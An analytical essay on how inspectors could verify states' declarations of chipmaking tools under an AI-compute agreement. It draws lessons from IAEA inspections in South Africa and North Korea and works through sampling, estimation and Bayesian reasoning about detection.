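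A state could avoid building a covert fab by adding undeclared tools to a declared one. With the earlier inputs, one hidden immersion scanner could expose about 2,900 wafers a month, which at a 20 percent yield is enough for roughly 126,000 H100 equivalents a year. The fab would need spare capacity in its other tools and a way to hide the extra wafers. Its building, stacks and substation would look the same with twelve scanners as with ten, so a search from outside could not detect the two extra scanners.

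## What site visits can confirm and what they miss

An inspector inside a declared fab could walk up to an unlisted scanner and read its serial number. Visits can also settle questions that records leave open, such as whether a crate still contains a machine. They are worse at finding things nobody has pointed the inspectors towards. In 1992, the IAEA's team in South Africa saw every place it asked to see and found no evidence that the country's list of facilities was incomplete, but six months later the president announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons.

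### Two buildings the team saw in 1992

South Africa's initial report listed 15 nuclear facilities. By the IAEA's account, its team visited nine of them and 11 unlisted installations, including workshops, component stores and a uranium ore works. The team chose two of the unlisted installations because of outside information. Of the six listed facilities it did not visit, three were already under IAEA safeguards.

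IAEA inspectors visited Building 5000, in a valley at the edge of the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reports that the IAEA had learned of the building from Western intelligence. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) said its reactor development group had used it as a critical facility, where engineers bring uranium just to the point of a chain reaction, and had abandoned it in the early 1980s. The inspectors found it unoccupied, with some waste and redundant equipment inside, which was consistent with the AEC's account. They took environmental samples, but their report does not give the results.

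The AEC's statements about the building were true but left out the purpose of the experiments. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes a 35-kilogram stack of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that engineers assembled there to check the computer codes for a bomb. In the control building next door, an operator used a metre stick to push one part of an actual device's uranium towards the other.

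The other site was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. The team saw a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide, with a concrete floor. The team's hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. A large concrete ramp, apparently cast on site, ran along one side. The team took samples and reported "no evidence" that anyone had used the location to test nuclear explosives.

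### What was under the shed

The shed almost certainly stood over a shaft for a nuclear test. South Africa drilled two such shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s, the deeper one nearly 400 metres deep. After the superpowers noticed the work in 1977, South Africa covered both with concrete slabs and left, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Stumpf says a team went back in 1987 to inspect the shafts and put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them. Kelley describes the same building as a fake garage where a stand for draining engine oil hid the top of the shaft. The concrete ramp in the IAEA's report was probably that stand, though no source says so outright.

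Kelley dates the inspectors' first visit to 1993, but the IAEA had published its description of the shed in September 1992, so he must have made a mistake or meant the first visit by the weapons experts. He writes that inspectors eventually found the hole but doesn't say how. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Rendering Useless of South African Test Shafts by ARMSCOR* (1993) describes inspectors drilling through the cement covers of both shafts that June, before workers filled them.

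The statement about testing was accurate, since nobody had exploded a nuclear device at Vastrap. But the team had an unusually good lead, because newspapers had reported the test preparations in 1977. Pabian (1995) writes in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* that this exposure removed most doubts about South Africa's intentions. The inspectors went to the right building on the right range and noted the odd piece of concrete, but their report did not mention a shaft. They could have asked for the building's drawings or for permission to drill. Inspectors who find a freshly built wall in a fab should have the right to see behind it.

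### The disclosure of March 1993

On 24 March 1993, President de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons, started a seventh and dismantled them all. Two members of the IAEA's team happened to be in the country and visited some of the main sites the next day. The team made three longer visits between April and August. The IAEA's list of the places it saw in that period has ten entries. The team had been to only two of them in 1992, Pelindaba and Vastrap.

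The most important of the others was the Circle plant, where the state arms company Armscor had made most of the weapons. It was in a hollow inside a vehicle test centre, 8 kilometres from Pelindaba according to Kelley or about 15 according to the IAEA. About 150 people could work there at a time. Covered parking hid their cars, and managers refused a request for a volleyball court because the site was meant to look like a storage depot. The team had the right to request access to Circle in 1992 but had no reason to do so.

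The list also included a vault at an ammunition depot and a disused coal mine where the first device had been stored. The AEC had mentioned one of the sites in 1992, a place near Mossel Bay where it had planned a research reactor. The team didn't go because nothing had been built there. The 1993 report adds that the reactor was also meant to be able to make plutonium and tritium for weapons.

Once the inspectors knew where to go, site visits worked well for confirming what South Africa had told them. South Africa had kept a box of documents for each device and logbooks that recorded the number of each part. In PNNL's series, Perricos, the team's leader, recalls spending about four days in a vault checking the surviving parts against these records. He couldn't read Afrikaans, so he brought a colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The numbers matched. This list-to-floor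 check was possible only because South Africa had decided to hand over the list.

### Whether South Africa had to declare the programme

Stumpf, who ran the AEC, argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal its past weapons work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies from the day a state joins, and the General Conference had asked the IAEA to check nuclear material and facilities, not programmes that had already ended. The dates support him. The last HEU left Circle on the night of 5 September 1991, and workers had decontaminated the plant by the time the safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. The initial report described the position at the end of that month, when Circle no longer held any nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security reaches the same conclusion as Stumpf.

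It is less clear whether the programme had really ended. Stumpf says that the dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. But according to Kelley, the weapons stayed intact at Circle, without their uranium, until 1993 in case the government changed its mind. The IAEA's chronology lists the destruction of the programme's documents as finished on 23 March 1993, the day before the announcement. Stumpf is probably right about the law, but most people would not call a programme closed while a plant still had complete bomb mechanisms in storage.

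An agreement on chipmaking tools could leave the same loophole. If a declaration covers only the sites that hold tools on the day it takes effect, a state can empty a building the week before and leave it off the list. The drafters could close most of this loophole by asking for every site that held a listed tool in the previous ten years and where each tool went.

Perricos was relieved by the disclosure "because otherwise we would have to say it". South Africa had declared far more HEU than its research reactor could have needed, and bombs were the obvious explanation. The team learned more from that quantity than from its site visits. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that inspectors suspected a weapons programme soon after they arrived in 1991, because of the store of weapon-grade metal, but that confidentiality rules kept them from saying so publicly. The published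 finding of "no evidence" of missing facilities therefore gave no hint of their suspicion.

### Walking through a fab

Inspectors visiting a fab would make two kinds of check. For the list-to-floor check, they pick serial numbers from the declaration and ask to see each machine. They choose the numbers after they arrive so that nobody can prepare only those machines. For the floor-to-list check, they walk along the bays, write down the machines they pass and look for them in the declaration. They should include machines that are switched off, under covers or behind partitions.

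Inspectors can check every scanner in a large fab, since there are only tens of them, but they may need to sample the process tools. If a fab has 1,000 process tools and ten are not on the list, inspectors who check 200 chosen at random from the floor have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

The serial plate is not enough to identify a tool, because someone with a drill can replace it in a few minutes. The tool's controller, the computer that runs it, normally stores its own identifying number, and the main modules carry numbers too. Inspectors can ask the operator to display the controller's number, then compare it with the plate and the manufacturer's records.

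| Where inspectors look | What might point to an unlisted tool | Innocent explanation, or way round the check |
|---|---|---|
| Serial plate and module numbers | Numbers that belong to different machines | A documented repair, or swapped plates |
| Controller identity | A number missing from the declaration | A replacement computer, or altered software |
| Empty bay | A vibration-proof base, fresh bolt marks, capped gas lines | Space for a future purchase |
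| Level below the floor | Pumps and ducts running for more tools than stand above | Spare capacity, or a cut connection |
| Factory software | Wafers with a printed layer but no record of a scanner | Research batches, or a second database |
| Stores | Crated modules, or parts for a model the fab doesn't list | Stock for another fab |
| Staff | Technicians with recent training on an unlisted model | Training for a purchase that fell through |

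The level below the cleanroom is probably the hardest part of a fab to clear of evidence before a visit. Tools get their power, gases and cooling from there, and many send exhaust back down. Workers can roll a small tool away overnight, but its pipes still lead to the place where it stood. An inspector who follows each pipe and cable upwards should arrive at a machine or at a capped end with a date on it.

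Inspectors can also use the factory software, which logs which machine did each step on each batch of wafers. They can stop a batch at random and check that all its exposures were done on declared scanners. Suppose the example fab from the capacity check, with 40 immersion passes per wafer, has 12 scanners but declared only ten. If it spread the work evenly, the chance that a batch had used neither hidden scanner would be (10/12)^40, or less than one in a thousand. A careful operator would therefore run the hidden scanners on separate batches and keep the records of those batches in a separate database. Inspectors could look for this by reading the labels on wafer carriers as they move around the floor and checking that each carrier is recorded in the main system.

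Interviews can fill in what the machines don't show. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for AI agreements, and note that both have strong precedents. A service technician knows how many scanners he looks after, and a shift roster shows how many operators the fab's managers think they need. Interviewers should avoid revealing what they already know. At an explosives range near Potchefstroom, the IAEA found a metal fragment that was unexpectedly contaminated with highly enriched uranium. According to Kelley, the inspectors worded their questions so as not to reveal the contamination. The South Africans resolved the question by explaining that they had machined the part on the same lathes as the uranium for their bombs.

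An answer that sounds false may come from a misunderstanding or from ignorance rather than a lie. Kelley recalls an inspector who nearly accused his guides of lying when they said a building was used to "burn in" electronics, because nobody could safely burn anything there. The phrase meant running new circuits for about a hundred hours to weed out faulty ones. At Somchem, an arms factory near Cape Town, the team learned of a small programme to make armour-piercing weapons from depleted uranium. The team's escorts from the foreign ministry and Armscor had not known about it. Inspectors should question the people who run the machines, with an interpreter who knows the industry's technical terms.

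### How many random visits it takes

Suppose that there are M places where a state could be hiding tools, that D of them really do contain some, and that inspectors visit n places chosen at random. If they always recognise a hidden tool when they are in the right place, the chance of finding at least one of the D sites is

P = 1 − C(M − D, n) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible itineraries that miss every hiding place.

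If two of 400 candidate sites hide tools and inspectors visit 100 at random, the chance that they miss both is (300 × 299) / (400 × 399), or 0.56. They therefore have a 44 percent chance of finding at least one. To reach 90 percent, they need 274 visits, more than two-thirds of all the sites. If the state had spread its tools over ten sites, 100 visits would give a 95 percent chance, so a state that understands this will put all its hidden tools in one or two places.

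Making 274 visits would be expensive but not unreasonable. If each visit took a team five working days, six teams could finish in about a year. For comparison, the IAEA carried out 22 missions in South Africa between November 1991 and September 1993, with more than 150 inspections at individual facilities and other locations.

The formula makes two assumptions that favour the inspectors. The first is that they recognise what they see, which the shed at Vastrap gives some reason to doubt. If they had only an even chance of noticing hidden tools at the right site, the 44 percent would fall to 23, and visiting all 400 sites would give them only a 75 percent chance of detection. The second is that the hiding places are among the 400. A list of South African nuclear sites drawn up in 1992 would not have included a vehicle test centre, so visiting every place on it would not have led inspectors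 to Circle.

### What good leads change

Inspectors would rarely choose sites purely at random, because sellers' records, power data and informants would make some look more suspicious. Suppose this evidence points to 40 of the 400 sites, and each of the two hiding places has a 70 percent chance of being among them. Visiting those 40 would give a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3²) of finding at least one hiding place, compared with 19 percent for 40 random visits and slightly under 91 percent for 274 random visits.

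| Visits | Chance of visiting at least one of two hiding places |
|---|---|
| 40 at random | 19% |
| 100 at random | 44% |
| 274 at random | 90% |
| 40 chosen from leads that catch 40 percent of hiding places | 64% |
| 40 chosen from leads that catch 70 percent of hiding places | 91% |
| The same 40, plus 60 at random from the rest | 94% |

The extra 60 random visits protect against a state that knows how the inspectors choose sites, even though they seem to add little. If the state had kept both sites away from everything that attracts attention, the 40 chosen visits would find nothing, but the 60 random ones would still have a 31 percent chance of finding something.

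Leads also help inspectors know what to look for. A team that knows the serial number of a missing scanner can search for its controller and modules, and ask the staff about that machine. The team at Vastrap had been told where to go, but it is unclear whether anyone had told it to expect a shaft under the floor.

Inspectors can also turn small observations into leads. Kelley mentions an oddly shaped white truck that had been seen at Pelindaba, at Vastrap and at the headquarters of the company that ran Circle. The truck was a mobile darkroom, but its presence linked the three sites. A toolmaker's service van that regularly visits an unlisted warehouse would deserve the same attention.

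### Notice, and moving tools before a visit

Two treaties offer models for access: the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force the same year. The Convention lets any member call for a challenge inspection of another.

| | Additional Protocol | Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
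| Who starts it | The IAEA | Any member state, unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours |
| Where | Nuclear sites and other declared places, and other locations mainly for environmental sampling | Any place in the inspected state |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting | 12 hours before the team reaches the country, then up to 108 more before it gets inside the site |
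| Protection of secrets | The state may limit what inspectors see, but must still let them do what credible assurance requires | The state may cover equipment and log off computers, or let inspectors choose a sample of buildings |

The IAEA routinely uses its right of access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has to request a challenge inspection, and none did in the first 25 years, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation. An inspection right doesn't deter much if nobody uses it, so the inspectorate for chipmaking tools should be able to decide on visits itself, as the IAEA does.

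The rules on where inspectors can go would have to be closer to those of the Chemical Weapons Convention than to those of the nuclear Additional Protocol. Under the Protocol, inspectors at an unlisted location rely largely on samples, since a cloth wiped across a surface can pick up uranium particles years after the material was there. A lithography scanner leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to go inside and look, and they would need the right to do so in warehouses and display factories as well as fabs.

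Twenty-four hours' notice is probably short enough for scanners, since removing one without ruining it would take days, but a small inspection machine could be on a truck within hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows about five days between notice and entry, long enough to remove many process tools. It partly compensates by requiring the state to log vehicles leaving the site, starting no later than 12 hours after the team reaches the country. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits themselves.

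A state could also move tools between sites during a long series of visits. If inspectors visit ten fabs in ten weeks, the state can truck unlisted tools from the tenth fab to the first after inspectors have left the first. The IAEA guarded against this in South Africa in August 1992 by checking the physical inventories of its nuclear facilities at nearly the same time. Doing this for every process tool in a large country would take too many people, but inspectors could count the scanners at every site in the same week and count the other tools later. Until they finish, the agreement could ban all tool movements that the state had not announced.

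Tags help with the same problem, and they can be very simple. When workers capped one of the shafts at Vastrap, birds and rodents ran across the wet concrete. Kelley points out that nobody could have reproduced their tracks after replacing the cap. Close-up photographs of the scratches and welds on a scanner's frame could serve the same purpose.

### Access rights and trade secrets

South Africa's cooperation was exceptional. It invited the IAEA to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", in Stumpf's words, and opened sites that the treaty gave inspectors no clear right to see. Access still had practical limits. Perricos recalls a flight to Vastrap on which the air force had the wrong coordinates and circled looking for the range. Inspectors who depend on the host for transport should carry their own maps.

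Kelley describes two exceptions that the IAEA accepted in advance for the 1993 visits. Its staff could not investigate the programme's foreign suppliers, because people and companies still in South Africa might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the weapons. Kelley thinks neither exception did much harm. For chipmaking tools, though, a ban on questions about suppliers would do great harm, because the link between a machine and its sale is the best evidence inspectors have.

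The scope of the visits caused more trouble. At Somchem, the managers put the team in a conference room and showed a publicity film to keep it occupied. The film included a workshop that wound carbon fibre into tubes for missiles, and the inspectors recognised the technique as one also used to make rotors for uranium centrifuges. When they asked to see the workshop, the managers left the room, came back with a foreign ministry official and refused, saying that centrifuges were outside the scope of the investigation. Kelley later learned that South Africa had a promising centrifuge programme based on rotors from that factory. He writes that the programme's hardware and documents disappeared, and that many South Africans ended up working with A. Q. Khan's Pakistani smuggling network.

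If a rule covered only "tools for making AI chips", a fab owner could refuse inspectors access to a hall full of immersion scanners by saying that the scanners made memory or camera sensors. It would be safer to base access on the type of machine, regardless of what its owner says it makes.

A fab owner's competitors could learn a great deal from the recipes on a tool's screen, the yield charts on a wall or the order of machines in a bay. But inspectors who are counting tools don't need most of this. The owner could cover the screens, let the inspectors see only the page with the controller's identity, and photograph the serial plates with its own camera while they watch. If the owner wanted to close off a room, it would have to show what was inside some other way, such as a view from the door or an inspection by one agreed person.

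The 1993 visits worked in much this way. Inspectors from states without nuclear weapons could not receive bomb designs, so Kelley, an American with the right clearance, conducted all the interviews that touched on design. A cleared Russian contractor helped in June. Kelley's colleagues examined equipment and dates, and he reported his findings to the Director General without the design details. He says some inspectors from other states still pressed hard for design information. The equivalent risk in a fab is an inspector who used to work for a competitor or hopes to work for one, so the agreement would need rules on whom the inspectorate can hire and where inspectors can work afterwards.

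Secrecy also led to the loss of inspection records, which nobody seems to have intended. The IAEA kept the detailed notes and photographs from 1993 locked up and gave no copies to its member states. When staff looked for them in 2004, after several office moves and retirements, they found almost nothing. Some of the papers turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Perricos's notes went into the Director General's safe, and Perricos no longer knows what happened to them. If the records of a tool inspection were lost in the same way, a later team could not tell a newly hidden scanner from one that the first team had already seen and explained. The inspectorate should keep at least two sealed copies, in different places.

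## Judging whether the declaration is complete

Inspectors can prove that a declared scanner exists by visiting it, but they cannot prove that the declaration omits no scanners, because that would require searching every building in the country at the same moment. Each search that finds nothing makes a serious omission less likely, and inspectors can at best reduce that probability to a level the other parties will accept.

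The amount of searching needed to judge a declaration complete depends on the size of the omission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is mostly detectable if nobody hides it. If a state is actively hiding its sites, they don't think inspectors can rule out even one data centre with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The parties therefore have to agree on the significant gap, the smallest omission that would matter, before the search starts, because afterwards each government can pick the figure that suits the result.

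### How many hidden scanners would matter

The IAEA's unit for this in nuclear work is the "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a state needs for one bomb. AI has no equivalent of a bomb, but several proposed treaties would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits of 10^24 operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, and 10^27 in two others.

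An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, one chip does about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. Reaching 10^24 operations in a year therefore takes about 80 H100s, 10^25 takes about 800, and 10^27 takes about 79,000.

The next step is to work out how many such chips one hidden scanner could add:

chips a year = (wafers an hour × share of time in use × 8,760 / passes per wafer) × (dies per wafer × yield / dies per chip) × share surviving packaging

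The table assumes 80 large dies per wafer, two dies per chip, 75 percent of chips surviving packaging, and a chip with 60 percent of an H100's performance, as in the earlier examples.

| One hidden immersion scanner | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers an hour | 175 | 200 | 275 |
| Share of time in use | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Passes per wafer | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Yield | 5% | 20% | 40% |
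| Wafers a year | 9,600 | 35,000 | 54,000 |
| AI chips a year | 14,000 | 210,000 | 650,000 |
| H100 equivalents a year | 8,600 | 126,000 | 390,000 |

The scanner speed in the high case and the number of passes per wafer in the low case come from the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank paper on China's immersion scanners. *The Lithography Loophole* puts their speed at 275 to 330 wafers an hour and counts more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7-nanometre chip. A normal fab would print many of those layers on cheaper dry scanners, but a secret line with only one scanner would have to print every layer on that machine. The paper also gives a ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year per machine, assuming no stoppages, compared with 1.4 million in the middle case.

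These figures are upper limits on what a scanner adds, because production also requires etching machines, memory and packaging. Chinese production suggests that these other inputs matter a lot. In the middle case, three scanners could print the 1.6 million dies that the American Enterprise Institute says Huawei wants in 2026. Yet the paper estimates that Chinese companies bought nearly 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone. Either most of them must be used for other products, or something other than scanners is limiting AI chip output.

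For a limit of 10^27 operations, the significant gap is one scanner in the middle and high cases and about nine in the low case. For the two stricter limits, it is one scanner in every case, and in the middle case that scanner could expose enough wafers in only hours or days of working time. One immersion scanner therefore seems the right figure to write into an agreement. A gap that small would be hard to find because the capacity check can miss one or two scanners in a single fab, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on serial numbers.

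An undeclared etching machine matters much less, because it lets a fab make more chips only if etching was limiting its output. For process tools, drafters could define a significant gap as any set of undeclared machines that would together complete a small production line.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Inspectors with two separate lists of the same tools can estimate how many appear on neither. Suppose that makers' shipment files contain 1,000 tools of one type, that orders for spare parts refer to 600, and that 570 tools are in both. The shipment files thus include 95 percent of the tools known from parts orders. If those 600 are a fair sample of all the tools in the country, the shipment files include 95 percent of the whole as well, and the whole is 1,000 / 0.95, or about 1,053. In general,

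total = (list A × list B) / overlap

Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method gives a total of about 1,053 tools (1,000 × 600 ÷ 570). The two lists together name 1,030 different tools (1,000 + 600 − 570), so about 23 are on neither. Chance alone could make that estimate wrong by about 13 either way.

Inspectors can use the estimate to test the state's honesty. A complete declaration should contain about 23 tools that no outsider had recorded. If the state declares 1,050 tools, including 20 such tools, that is a good sign. If it declares only tools that foreign companies have on file, it has probably guessed which tools the inspectors know about and left out the rest.

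The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect a tool's chance of being on the other. This condition fails when a state deliberately hides tools. Suppose the state has 50 more tools, which it bought through a dealer who kept no records and which it maintains with parts stripped from old machines. Its concealment keeps all 50 off both lists. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 1,053 when the true total is about 1,103. The method can therefore account for tools missing because of poor record-keeping, but not for tools deliberately kept out of the records.

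The formula can also overestimate the number of tools. Very old tools may have dropped out of the shipment files but need the most spare parts, which reduces the overlap between the two lists. With an overlap of 500 instead of 570, the formula would give 1,200 tools, about 100 of them on neither list.

A third source helps if a state would have to use different means to defeat it. Suppose inspectors list 200 tools on the floors of the fabs they visit and find only 180 of them in the shipment files. The files would then cover about 90 percent of tools instead of 95 percent, which raises the estimated total to about 1,111. The lower coverage suggests that shipment files and parts orders miss some of the same machines. The inspectors' list doesn't help with tools in buildings they never enter.

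Researchers who count AI hardware sometimes check how complete a list is by comparing it with an independent total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. The estimate comes from comparing the dataset's combined performance with public estimates of chip production and sales.

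Estimates are much less certain when people hide what is being counted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median estimate.

### How much clean checks should reassure

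Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several searches that found nothing. Take an invented example in which a government starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that another state has a hidden fab. Each check has a 50 percent chance of finding the fab if it exists and never raises a false alarm. After one clean check, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11 percent

After four clean checks it is 1.5 percent, provided the checks fail independently of one another.

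Now suppose that 30 percent of possible hidden fabs are of a kind that every check misses, such as a chip production line inside a display factory that gets its supplies through a declared fab. To keep the comparison fair, each check still finds half of all hidden fabs, so it must find about 71 percent of the rest.

| Clean checks | Chance of a hidden fab, independent checks | Chance of a hidden fab, shared blind spot |
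|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% |

With the blind spot, the probability of a hidden fab never falls below 7 percent, however many checks of the same kind inspectors add. A different kind of check would lower it much further. If an informant programme had a 50 percent chance of exposing any hidden fab, including one in a display factory, and it found none, the probability would fall from 7.1 percent to 3.7 percent.

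Baker and colleagues build their verification scheme for AI from six layers that they consider largely independent. For chipmaking tools, independence is the assumption that most needs testing, because a fab inside an existing factory could go undetected in satellite images, power records and permits alike.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A rival government that began by putting the chance of an incomplete declaration at 50 percent would still put it at 23 percent after four clean checks, allowing for the blind spot, and nobody could prove by calculation that 50 percent was wrong. Inspectors should therefore publish how likely each check was to find something hidden and let each government choose its own starting probability. The detection rates are also judgements unless somebody tests them, for example by having a friendly state hide a few tools and seeing whether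 inspectors find them.

### What should happen after a discrepancy

A discrepancy will eventually turn up. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis ends at detection and doesn't specify the response. An agreement on tools could adapt the nuclear system's sequence of steps, which starts with written questions and requests for documents.

The state might answer by amending its declaration. An agreement should make this easy at first, because large companies will find machines they had forgotten, and a manager who expects punishment for reporting one will be tempted to keep quiet. For the first 90 days, say, a state could add tools without penalty. But it could also declare too little, wait to see what inspectors had noticed, and then add only that, so the sellers' lists should stay sealed until the 90 days are over. Inspectors should also keep every version of the declaration,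 since a long series of late additions from one company would be informative even if each had an innocent explanation.

After the grace period, an omission would count as a possible violation, and inspectors could ask for access beyond the declared sites. The IAEA calls such a visit a special inspection. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) quotes the agency's safeguards agreement with North Korea, which allows a special inspection if the agency's information, including the state's explanations, "is not adequate" for it to do its job. The agency must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to get access to new places. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without delay. If the state still doesn't comply, the Board can report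 the matter to the UN Security Council. The IAEA went through nearly all of these steps with North Korea within a year.

### North Korea's plutonium

In its initial report, submitted on 4 May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). Its officials said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, and that technicians had separated it in a single campaign in spring 1990 at a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The foreign minister told visitors from the Carnegie Endowment that the IAEA could see any facility, "even those not on the initial inventory" (Los Angeles Times 1992).

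Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and wiped cloths over the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium. The plant's operators were willing to provide samples of the most radioactive waste but had no equipment to collect them, so they improvised, and North Korea said that some of them received excessive doses of radiation. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples, and three results contradicted the declaration.

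The glove boxes gave the wrong dates. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.048 × years) − 1

By this formula, the ratio would be about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If there had been only one campaign, in 1990, all the wipes should have given an age of about two years. According to Albright, the wipes instead indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

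The plutonium that North Korea presented also didn't match the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same share. The share in the waste and glove boxes was different, which implied that the plant had processed other rods as well. Finally, the IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which again implied more plutonium.

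These measurements showed that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. The extra plutonium was a few tens of grams at most if it came from research reactor fuel, but it could have been several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. In January 1993 IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". Albright, who also drew on intelligence, thought 6 to 13 kilograms possible, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

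North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly accounted for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove boxes. North Korea produced few operating records to support its account.

Waste could have settled the question, because separating more plutonium leaves more of it. American satellite photographs showed two probable waste stores near the laboratory, both camouflaged shortly before inspections began. One was an outdoor store buried under soil and landscaping. The other was a two-storey building with earth piled around its lower floor, and earlier photographs showed trenches running to it from the laboratory, apparently for pipes. Inspectors had walked through this building in September 1992 without equipment that could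 detect a basement, and had thought it had only one storey.

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally asked for access to both sites. North Korea refused because the sites were military and the request relied on information from another country. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the information. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, nine months after the first inconsistencies, the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

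They became harder to resolve in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading the Yongbyon reactor. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions to test the claim that nearly all the fuel had been in the reactor since 1986. North Korea removed the fuel so quickly, using a machine unknown to Western intelligence, that this was impossible by 2 June. It offered to let inspectors sample rods in the storage pond, but nobody could tell which positions those rods had come from. An agreement on chipmaking tools should require a state to leave disputed machines and their records untouched until inspectors have finished.

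### Why inspectors accepted South Africa's discrepancy

North Korea's declaration gave stronger grounds for suspicion than South Africa's, even though less material was in question. Outsiders suspected North Korea of hiding enough for one or two bombs, while the uncertainty in South Africa's uranium balance was equivalent to about ten. But South Africa's discrepancy was a small difference between large, badly measured quantities, which poor bookkeeping can produce. North Korea's samples contradicted specific statements it had made. It had declared one reprocessing campaign and the samples indicated three, which measurement error could not explain.

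The two governments also responded differently. South Africa reopened its records and gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit places connected with its former weapons programme. In PNNL's interviews, Perricos, the team's leader, says that "the more transparency we have, the more we can accept certain things that exist".

A state's openness should count in its favor for whatever it lets inspectors check, but it is weaker evidence about everything else. In 1992 South Africa was opening its enrichment records while saying nothing about its bombs. North Korea promised access to any site, then refused access to two sites nine months later. If a government offers tours of 50 fabs, inspectors should still check its other buildings as thoroughly as they otherwise would.

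### False alarms from poor bookkeeping

Most discrepancies will be mistakes, sometimes by the people doing the checking. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) corrected an error in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. This added about 1 million H100 equivalents that did not exist, or 5 percent of the world total, and an inspector who trusted the figure could have spent months looking for them.

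Suppose a comparison of 10,000 declared tools with outside records produces 105 differences, of which 100 come from clerical errors and five from hidden tools. An accusation based on one difference chosen at random would be wrong about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors can do better by looking for patterns. Clerical errors should be scattered across companies, years and types of machine, or trace back to one bad source, such as a merger that lost a set of files. Five missing tools that include a scanner, a resist coater and an etching machine, all delivered to the same city within a few months, look more like part of a production line.

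An accusation can also arrive without enough detail to check. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV scanners had reached China. ASML denied it, and by late July nobody had made supporting evidence public, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). A missing EUV scanner would exceed any sensible significant gap, so an inspectorate could not ignore the claim. It could ask ASML for the serial number and last known location of every EUV scanner the company has shipped, then send inspectors to see each one. If they found them all, the suspicion would be wrong unless it concerned parts or a copy.

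### How to word a finding

The IAEA worded its findings carefully in both countries. On South Africa's uranium, it reported "no evidence" of omissions in 1992, then used the stronger phrase "reasonable to conclude" in 1993. On hidden sites, it said only that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. This was the weakest of the three statements, since an agency may lack information only because nobody has provided it.

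After North Korea refused an inspection, the IAEA's Board found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The finding didn't accuse North Korea of making bombs, but it made North Korea bear the consequences of its refusal. An agreement on chipmaking tools should adopt the same principle, so that a state can't get a neutral verdict by blocking the inspection that would have settled the matter.

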